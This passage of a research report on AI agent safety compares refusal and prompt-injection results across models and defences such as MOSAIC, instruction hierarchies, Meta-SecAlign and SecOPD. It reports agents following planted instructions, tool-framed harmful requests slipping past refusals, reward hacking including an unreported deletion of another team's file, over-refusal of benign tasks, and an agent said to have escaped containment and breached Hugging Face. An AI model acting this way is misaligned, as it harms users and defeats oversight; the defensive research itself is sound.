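| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B improved most in safety, with its harm score halving from 0.18 to 0.09. Qwen3-4B improved mainly on benign tasks. The share it completed nearly doubled after training, and its output on these tasks fell from more than 1,100 tokens per turn to about 260.

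Phi-4, a Microsoft model, became less safe on most measures. Before training, it refused 43% of the benign AgentHarm tasks. Training made it more willing to act in general, including on planted instructions. A developer who applies the method to a cautious model may therefore get a more useful agent that is also easier to hijack.

Results also vary between runs of the same training. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings, and the share of harmful tasks it refused ranged from 75% to 94%. The share of benign tasks refused ranged from 8% in the run that refused the fewest harmful tasks to 31% in the run that refused the most, so some of the variation comes from differences in general caution. The run that refused 75% of harmful tasks was hardly better than the untrained model. Completion of benign tasks on Agent Security Bench stayed between 90% and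 95% in all six runs, so the fall to 84% in the table was probably due to chance.

Most of the protection came from refusals. When a model failed to refuse a harmful task, it usually did much of what the user wanted. The average harm score on these tasks was 0.52 for the trained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.89 for Qwen3-30B.

When Agarwal and colleagues removed the safety block but kept the refusal tool, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% under the full method, though hijacking succeeded less often (24% instead of 33%). Replacing the pairwise judge in the full method with the two-label judge lowered refusal to 79% and raised hijacking to 44%. That drop in refusal is within the range of the six repeated runs, so the evidence for the pairwise judge is clearer on hijacking than on refusal. The safety block doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model can write a sensible warning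 in it and then call the tool anyway. The trained Qwen3-4B opened the block on only 0.1% of turns and kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary plan.

Some of the benefit does not require training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool, both models went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%. GPT-4o also began refusing 19% of benign tasks, and GPT-5 began refusing 24%. A company could try the same change in its own harness before paying for training.

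Gains also carried over to other kinds of tool use. On a test of privacy during tool use, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-7B leaked sensitive information fell from 32% to 26%, and its answers became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leaks fell from 38% to 32%, but mostly because it became less helpful. Among its helpful answers, the leak rate fell only from 42% to 41%. On a benchmark of ordinary tool use over several turns, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in the basic category rose from 21% to 28.5%, so the refusal tool had not made it worse at harmless work, though it was still a weak agent.

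ToolSafety, a dataset presented at EMNLP 2025, is for supervised training instead. Its examples cover openly harmful requests, indirectly harmful requests, and tasks in which the harm develops over several steps. For the multi-step tasks, its developers generated whole trajectories. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the data made both models safer, including in the indirect and multi-step cases, with little loss of helpfulness. A ready-made dataset is easier to use than MOSAIC, which needs simulated environments and a judge during training. But supervised training requires someone to decide in advance the right action at each step, and Agarwal and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because such labels are usually missing.

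### An order of precedence for instructions

A model trained with MOSAIC often responds to a planted instruction by refusing, which leaves the user's task unfinished. After training, Qwen3-30B followed the planted instruction in 18% of attacked runs and refused in 71%, so it could have finished the user's task in at most 11%. GPT-5 as an ordinary agent followed the instruction in 3% and refused in none, so it could have finished the task in up to 97%. If an agent stops whenever it reads a suspicious line, anyone who can email it can block its work by including such a line.

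Training against hijacking therefore teaches a model whose instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models with operating systems, in which a program from the internet has fewer rights than the system itself. A language model without such levels treats every instruction as if it came from the most trusted source. The paper proposes ranking the sources and training the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

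In OpenAI's current version, system messages from the model's provider come first, followed by messages from the developer of the application, then the user's messages and finally tool output. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. The model starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranking. At each level it keeps only the responses that also obey that level's instructions:

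allowedᵢ = allowedᵢ₋₁ ∩ obeysᵢ, if any response remains

allowedᵢ = allowedᵢ₋₁, if none remains

Here obeysᵢ is the set of responses that follow the instructions at level i. Suppose the system message forbids sending mail outside the company, the employee asks for a summary of her inbox, and one of the emails contains an order to forward everything to an outside address. No response can satisfy both the ban and the planted order, so the rule drops the order.

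If the system message contains no such ban, the formula, read literally, allows the model to follow the planted order, because a response that summarises the inbox and also forwards the mail obeys every instruction. Under the hierarchy, a company may therefore have to write explicit limits into its system message. A stricter rule, that a model never takes orders from tool output, avoids this problem.

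gpt-oss uses the same ranking, with the model's own earlier messages placed between the user's and tool output. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the system message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. In the tests, a user message tries to extract the system prompt, to make the model grant access without permission, or to make it reveal a protected phrase or password. The scores are the share of cases in which the higher-ranked message won.

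| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to gain access | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Protecting a phrase set in the system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Protecting a password set in the system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Protecting a phrase set by the developer | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
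| Protecting a password set by the developer | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The user got past the system message in 22% of the access tests with gpt-oss-120b and in about 8% with o4-mini. OpenAI did not know why its open-weight models did worse. It warned that a system message may protect developers who use these models less than it protects OpenAI with o4-mini. It also said developers can fine-tune the open-weight models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

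None of these attacks came through a tool. The hostile text in the access test is in the user's message, even though OpenAI calls the test "prompt injection hijacking". The scores therefore do not measure how often instructions planted in an email could take over an assistant built on gpt-oss.

Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later used reinforcement learning to train the closed model GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions. Each task has a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. An attacker model writes the lower-priority message, tries it on the model in training and revises it several times. Because a program scores the responses, the model cannot earn reward by persuading a lenient judge. Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts GPT-5-Mini handled correctly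 rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on an internal set of planted instructions, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on a public set that mixes planted instructions with other conflicts.

The training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The training also had to include harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system message says is not confidential. Without them, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831. OpenAI has released the training tasks, so developers of open-weight models can use them.

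The examples can come from programs instead of an attacker model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each, which gives a preference pair of one answer that obeys the higher-ranked instruction and one that obeys the lower. Existing rankings have few levels compared with the number of parties in a large organisation. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and states that no earlier published recipe goes beyond three or four.

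### Preference pairs made from planted instructions

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley (2025) apply the stricter rule in *Meta-SecAlign*. They add a message type for untrusted data and train the model to use its contents as information but never as instructions. The harness has to put every email and web page into that message type. If it pastes an email into the user's message instead, nothing marks the text as untrusted.

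The training data come from a public set of ordinary requests, most of which have nothing to do with security. Chen and colleagues build each preference pair in four steps:

1. They take a request with some accompanying data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
2. They take an unrelated request, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data.
3. They have the model answer the original request without the insertion. This recipe is the preferred answer.
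4. They have the model answer the inserted question by itself. This account of yoga is the rejected answer.

Given the data with the insertion, DPO then raises the probability of the recipe relative to the yoga answer. Nothing in the example is harmful. The model learns to ignore the question because of where it appears. Many planted instructions are also wrong only because of where they appear. For example, an order to forward an email is acceptable when it comes from the employee.

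The position of planted instructions in the training data can strongly affect whether the trained model remains useful. SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's own request. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model returned an empty reply when a user asked it to adjust a rent payment. With planted instructions only at the end, Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. When about half of them came at the start, it completed 84.5%.

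The second detail is that the model's own answers worked better for training than those of the stronger GPT-5. On SEP, a test of instructions hidden in text, planted instructions succeeded 4.0% of the time with the model's own answers and 36.2% with GPT-5's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to style. When both answers sound like the model, they differ mainly in which instruction they follow.

The table gives results before and after training for four open-weight models. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack.

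| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, SEP | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% → 1.9% | 99.7% → 4.0% | 59.8% → 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% → 1.2% | 96.2% → 5.4% | 56.7% → 54.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% → 2.2% | 98.9% → 6.4% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 0.7% | 97.3% → 5.8% | 43.3% → 42.3% |

The training does little harm to the models' usefulness. Three of them lost one or two points on AgentDojo tasks. Llama 3.3 70B gained 25 points because it stopped producing unusable tool calls and restarting its work, though Chen and colleagues could not determine why it stopped. Its largest loss across eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 points, in web navigation. Llama 4 Scout lost about three points on a test of difficult science questions.

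A model can have a low attack success rate even if it can't tell data from instructions. Before any training, Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate on AgentDojo, but it also completed the fewest tasks. A model that often fails at the user's task will probably fail at the attacker's too. On SEP, where the inserted task is usually easy, Qwen3-4B followed 97.3% of planted instructions.

The protection carried over from recipes and general questions to tool use, although the training data contained no agent runs. The trained model could also work with text that contains commands. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of imperative sentences, the trained Llama 3.3 70B gave a correct paraphrase 78.9% of the time, while the original model did so 19.8% of the time. An office assistant needs this ability because ordinary email is full of requests.

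Meta SecAlign does not protect against a malicious user, because it treats the user's messages as trusted. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks that spread an instruction across several emails or web pages.

### What training can still achieve

Attacks tailored to a particular defence have defeated many trained defences. Open weights make such attacks easier to prepare, because an attacker can download the defended model and practise on it without anyone noticing. One method uses the model's own weights to search for a string of text that makes it obey a planted instruction. Meta SecAlign training reduced this method's success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 98.1% to 47.1%. Chen and colleagues say the problem is not solved.

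Newer training methods have made adapted attacks much less successful, at least in tests on text. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, start from a weakness in how DPO and GRPO score answers. A hijacked model often does both jobs, first summarising the inbox as asked and then following the planted order. A single score for the whole answer cannot separate the good part from the bad. SecOPD scores every token. The model writes an answer to the data with the planted instruction, and a frozen copy of the original model then rates each token as if the instruction had never been there:

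score = ln (probability from the frozen copy, clean data) − ln (probability from the model, attacked data)

Suppose the model gives a word of the summary a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.7. The word scores about +0.3. A word that begins the forwarding order might get 0.6 from the model but only 0.001 from the copy, because nothing in the copy's input calls for forwarding. That word scores about −6.4. Training therefore keeps the summary and suppresses the forwarding. The frozen copy needs no security training of its own, because its input never includes the attack.

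Peng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with an attacker model trained separately against each version of the target. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 1,024 SEP examples. It succeeded on 97.9% of the examples against the original model, 94.0% after Meta SecAlign, 61.2% after GRPO and 9.0% after SecOPD. The model's usefulness scores stayed within a few points of the original's.

The SEP examples involve no tools, so the 9.0% is not a rate for agents. Peng and colleagues tested tool use with a fixed attack on AgentDojo. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time after SecOPD and 5.5% after Meta SecAlign. Chen and colleagues had measured 2.2% for Meta SecAlign on the same model and benchmark, with the model's reasoning switched off. The two methods are thus hard to tell apart under a fixed attack, and SecOPD's large advantage appears only when the attacker adapts.

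Another approach is to train the model on attacks adapted to it. In *SecPO* (2026), an attacker model proposes several phrasings of each planted instruction, a judge picks the one that works best against the current model, and the model trains on that one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 NVIDIA H200 processors. The resulting attacks are public, and a developer who fine-tunes on them instead of generating new ones can still get a significant part of the protection.

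Training can also slow human attackers. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try to make models break their rules, let them refine each attack, and offered a shared bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, with an average of 33 attempts per task. After the hierarchy training, they succeeded on 11.7%, with an average of 52 attempts. When a second copy of the trained model checked each response, as a guard model would, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

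## What tests find when the model acts instead of talks

If safety tuning taught a model to avoid a kind of harm in general, the model should refuse a harmful request whether or not it has tools. Researchers test this by giving a model the same harmful goal twice, once as a question and once as a task with tools, and comparing its responses. In nearly all of these comparisons, the model refuses less often when it can act, but the size of the drop varies widely between models.

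### AgentHarm and its chat-only version

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm*, which they call the first dataset of multi-step tasks from openly malicious users. Most of them worked at Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, or at the UK AI Security Institute. The dataset has 110 tasks in eleven categories, such as fraud, harassment and drugs. Each task comes in four versions, which differ in how detailed the request is and whether a hint names the first tool to call. One task asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a passport by email. The tools are simulated and return prepared results, so no email is sent.

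Most of the scoring uses fixed checks written by hand for each task, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email orders a passport. An agent that completes part of a task can therefore earn part of the harm score.

The leading models of 2024 differed widely in how often they refused harmful tasks. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of them, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9%, but it was also a weak agent, scoring only 42.7% on the harmless versions of the tasks. A jailbreak written for chatbots, with only small changes for agents, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals to 16.7%, and the model then did the harmful tasks about as competently as the harmless ones.

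To compare agents with chatbots, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the agent tasks as chat requests that needed only a plain answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the matching agent tasks. The gap was about seven points for each of three Claude models. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but all the published percentages are multiples of 1/44, so the comparison probably used 44. If so, each Claude gap is three requests, which is weak evidence for any one model. None of the four models in the comparison is open-weight.

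The agents' system prompt also included instructions to call all necessary tools and not to ask follow-up questions, which may discourage refusals. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusals on the main test rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. In their tests of MOSAIC, Agarwal and colleagues used a different harness and counting rule, and recorded no refusals from GPT-4o on the same benchmark. An agent's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt, the harness and the counting rule as well as on the model's weights.

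### The same intent as a question and as tool calls

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 1,040 pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. Both prompts in a pair have the same harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. For example, a manager could ask the assistant to reject all job applicants over fifty. He could instead ask it to read the dates of birth in the applicant database, filter the records by year and send the standard rejection letter to everyone on the resulting list.

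A separate language model compared the two prompts in each pair and classified 98.9% of the pairs as having the same meaning. The refusal rates below are for prompts that give the model the role of an agent.

| Model | Refused when stated directly | Refused as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The three models' refusal rates on direct requests are within nine points of one another. gpt-oss-20b has the highest rate on direct requests but the lowest with tool operations, so a company that chose the model that refused the most direct requests would have picked the one with the largest drop. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason about a written safety policy, so that kind of training does not by itself make a model refuse as often with tool operations as it does on direct requests.

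Compliance also varied with the type of harm. Models complied with more than half of the tool-framed requests in categories such as fraud and discrimination, but kept refusing hate speech at high rates. Hate speech is harmful because of its words, which have to appear even in a tool call. Fraud can consist of steps that each look like ordinary office work, such as looking up a customer, changing a field and sending a letter.

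The study checks its results with McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no outcomes. The test ignores every pair in which the model did the same thing both times. If b pairs went from refusal to compliance when the request took the form of tool operations, and c pairs went the other way, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the framing made no difference, b and c would be about equal and the statistic would be small. A value above 10.8 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest drop in refusals. If it answered all 1,040 pairs, its refusals fell from about 839 to 727, so b − c is 112. The least favourable split that fits those totals is b = 313 and c = 201, which still gives a statistic of about 24. The reported p-value is below 0.001 for all three models after correction for multiple comparisons.

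The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but many are variants of a smaller set of seed prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values indicate. This hardly matters for a drop of 40 points, but it could matter for Claude's drop of 11.

### Tools, wording and the system prompt

The two requests in a pair like this differ both in whether they involve tools and in whether they read like a description of a misdeed. Other studies vary these conditions separately.

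*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the harmful tasks from AgentHarm. Refusals fall when the prompt merely lists tools, and they fall further when the model has to act through them. The model's internal representation of the request also begins to shift once the tools are listed, before any instruction to use them.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text, with and without tools, under a short prompt and a long one that sets out a reasoning procedure. Tool use raises the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 points under the short prompt and 4.2 points under the long one, so the long prompt is not the cause. Changing what the tools return makes no difference either. This effect of about four points is far smaller than the 40-point drop for gpt-oss-20b. Much of that drop may therefore come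 from the wording of the requests, although the two studies use different models and different harms.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested what a model does in a tool call after it has refused the same request in conversation. They gave five open-weight models sets of tools from finance, healthcare, education and law, such as one that retrieves a patient record and one that changes a grade. They presented each harmful request in three forms: conversation without tools, a normal request with tools, and a request with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. They then checked the tool calls against twenty fixed rules. A rule might flag a call that asks for protected health data, or one that fills the approval ticket field with a phrase such as "skip approval". On harmless requests, the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs.

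The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in conversation. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests. When the same requests came with tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call after a refusal, normal prompt | Unsafe call after a refusal, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
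| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refuse almost equally often in conversation, but Qwen3-14B is more than twice as likely to act on a request it refused in conversation. Refusal rates in conversation therefore don't reliably predict how models will rank as agents. Command R 7B looks safest mainly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

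These models are older and smaller than the leading open-weight models of late 2026, and the harness was very simple, with no memory or planning. The prompts with tools name particular tools, so the wording changes here too.

The system prompt has a large effect on some models. Replacing a neutral description of the job with safety reminders cut the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. For Qwen the share fell from 63% to 39%, and for Mistral only from 25% to 23%. A company can add the reminders at no cost, but it would have to test their effect on its own model.

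Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in these activations, along which harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. This refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its level in conversation prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call instead of a safer one. The weaker signal explains part of the gap, but in most of the models the larger part remains unexplained.

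### The US government's tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested a much stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a company might.

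CAISI measured refusals with two kinds of request. The first was a private set of 30 single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code or getting past common defences. Much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders, so CAISI gave every message a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a low percentage of the messages, and the jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed.

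The second kind came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning working code that takes advantage of the flaw. On ten of these tasks, CAISI counted how many messages each agent completed, up to a limit of 300, before the model refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

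With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about a quarter. Even so, a model that refuses most of the 30 messages behaves very differently on the ten tasks.

That difference has two possible causes, because the 30 messages state a bad purpose and involve only conversation, while the ten tasks involve tools and state no bad purpose. CAISI emphasises the purpose, concluding that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nobody frames the work as malicious. To separate the two causes, CAISI would also have needed to test openly malicious tasks with tools and neutral questions about exploits without them. If GLM-5.2 refused the malicious tasks and answered the neutral questions, the difference would be due mainly to the stated purpose rather than the tools.

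An agent that does not refuse a task may still fail at it. On all 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the US models with their providers' filters off for these capability tests and on for the refusal tests. GLM-5.2 had no added filter in either, so the refusal tests compare an open-weight model alone with closed models that have their providers' filters.

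CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse because it tried to misuse the unaltered model only through prompts. Someone who has the weights can send the same prompts and also remove the model's refusals, so misuse may be easier than the tests suggest.

This reasoning applies to a malicious person with his own copy of the model. But an employee who types requests into a company's assistant can't change its weights, so CAISI's figures are an estimate of how often the model would comply with him, though that estimate depends on the choice of 30 messages and 30 jailbreaks.

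Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The published results include no openly malicious chat messages, so they don't show whether K3 refuses in conversation the tasks it attempts with tools.

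### Hijacking tests

In all the tests so far, the harmful request comes from the user. CAISI also tested whether an outsider could hijack GLM-5.2. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, puts the agent in a simulated workspace with made-up email, calendar entries and documents. The main test works as follows:

1. CAISI sets four malicious goals and plants instructions for each in an email, a calendar event or a document. This gives twelve combinations.
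2. For each model and each combination, it tries 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice cases and keeps the most successful one.
3. It then measures how often that attack succeeds on fresh cases. A partly completed malicious task also counts as a hijacking.

Choosing the best attack for each model imitates an outsider who prepares for a particular target, and testing that attack on new cases keeps a lucky result during selection from inflating the score. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. However, the attacks are public, so developers may have trained their models to resist them.

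CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, and these attacks worked better than the public ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one place to plant the instruction, with five runs of the search, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

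*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher attack success rates. It tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine with access to files, email and code. The 120 test cases cover five workplaces, such as a law office and a hospital administration, each with realistic files and colleagues. Each conversation runs for up to 64 turns, and the attack appears only after more than 40 turns of normal work.

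The harmful text reaches the agent through a skill file (working instructions for the agent), an email from an apparently trusted sender, or a web page. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the whole harmful action. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and took the majority result.

| Model in OpenClaw | Weights | Skill file | Email | Web page | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
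| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The two open-weight models followed attacks more often than some closed models and less often than others, so publishing the weights does not by itself make a model easier to hijack. Kimi K2.5 followed six in ten attacks, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a lower one than GPT-5.1.

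Every model was best at resisting attacks placed in web pages and worst at resisting those placed in skill files. A skill file is supposed to contain instructions, so training a model to treat incoming data only as information does little to protect it if the harness presents the file as part of the model's instructions. The company can control this risk by deciding who may write to such files.

CAISI's result of zero and Wei and colleagues' results of 40% to 75% come from different models and attacks. CAISI's main test used 31 ready-made attacks, whereas Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined theirs against leading models and adapted them to each workplace. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model's resistance.

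Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or carried out a destructive action in these tests, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. But Claude leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. Wei and colleagues also compared three planted web pages that looked the same but used different kinds of sentence. Claude checked orders against other sources but accepted false statements of fact and put them into its work. An office assistant might ignore a planted instruction to pay a new account but believe a planted statement that the supplier's account number has changed. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but training a model to resist planted instructions would not obviously teach it to resist planted facts.

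The agent framework may matter as well. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 48.6% and 45.8% of the time in two other frameworks, compared with 40.0% in OpenClaw. The percentages for the other two fit 72 cases rather than 120, and with samples that small the differences could be due to chance.

### Rankings of open and closed models

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Whitehead (2026) writes in a news report, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that open-weight models fared worst as autonomous agents.

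The tests above leave out harm that nobody asked for, but one of the tracker's benchmarks covers it. The benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

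Closed models differ greatly on this benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a customer who chose a closed model to avoid cheating could still have chosen an agent that cheats in most runs. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. In the one that ended on 27 November, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 ranked models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is from NVIDIA's family of downloadable models. Of the 4,508 people who took part, 1,179 broke at least one model.

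None of these rankings isolates the effect of publishing the weights, because open-weight and closed models mostly come from different developers, who have different budgets and put different amounts of work into safety. A fair test would need the same developer to train two otherwise equal models and publish the weights of only one. The rankings can still help a company compare particular models under the conditions of a particular test.

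### Defenders who want the help

Low refusal rates on exploit tasks are not bad for everyone. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, took credentials, and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

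Hugging Face first sent the log to closed models through their APIs. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, these were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

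AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the intruder turned out to be an agent built on OpenAI's models that had escaped containment. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company's business is sharing open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, similarly argues that safeguards that stop legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models.

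The case supports part of this argument by showing that a defender may need a model that will read attack code, and that a copy on the defender's own servers can be the only one available in time. But Hugging Face needed help analyzing logs, which a model could provide while still refusing to build a new exploit. Hugging Face also describes being blocked by the protections that providers put around their hosted models, so the case is little evidence of what the models themselves would have refused. Hugging Face states that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

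Attackers can exploit the same difficulty. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled break-ins passed off their requests to models as legitimate defence work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, therefore proposes giving verified users more access instead of removing the safeguards for everyone. OpenAI did something similar after the intrusion by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A developer of open weights can't do this, because everyone downloads the same file.

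Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, argues in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that refusal rules for security work often block legitimate defenders when based on broad topics or the user's stated intent, yet fail when an attacker disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. The company proposes judging the content of the request instead. GLM-5.2's results fit this criticism, since the model mostly refused when the message stated a bad purpose and never refused the exploit tasks, which stated none.

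Unlike the tasks in AgentHarm, CAISI's ten exploit tasks have no harmless counterparts, such as ordinary defensive work, so they can't be used to measure how well a model distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. A model that stopped at the first message of every security task would have received the best possible score, even though it would have been useless to Hugging Face in July.

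## What further training does to safety tuning

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model before they use it. A company might train its office assistant on a few thousand records of its staff booking meetings and answering mail. Even if the records contain nothing harmful and the company doesn't want the assistant to refuse less, fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model's refusals depend on, so test results for the released model may not apply to the company's version.

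### Harmless data and refusals in conversation

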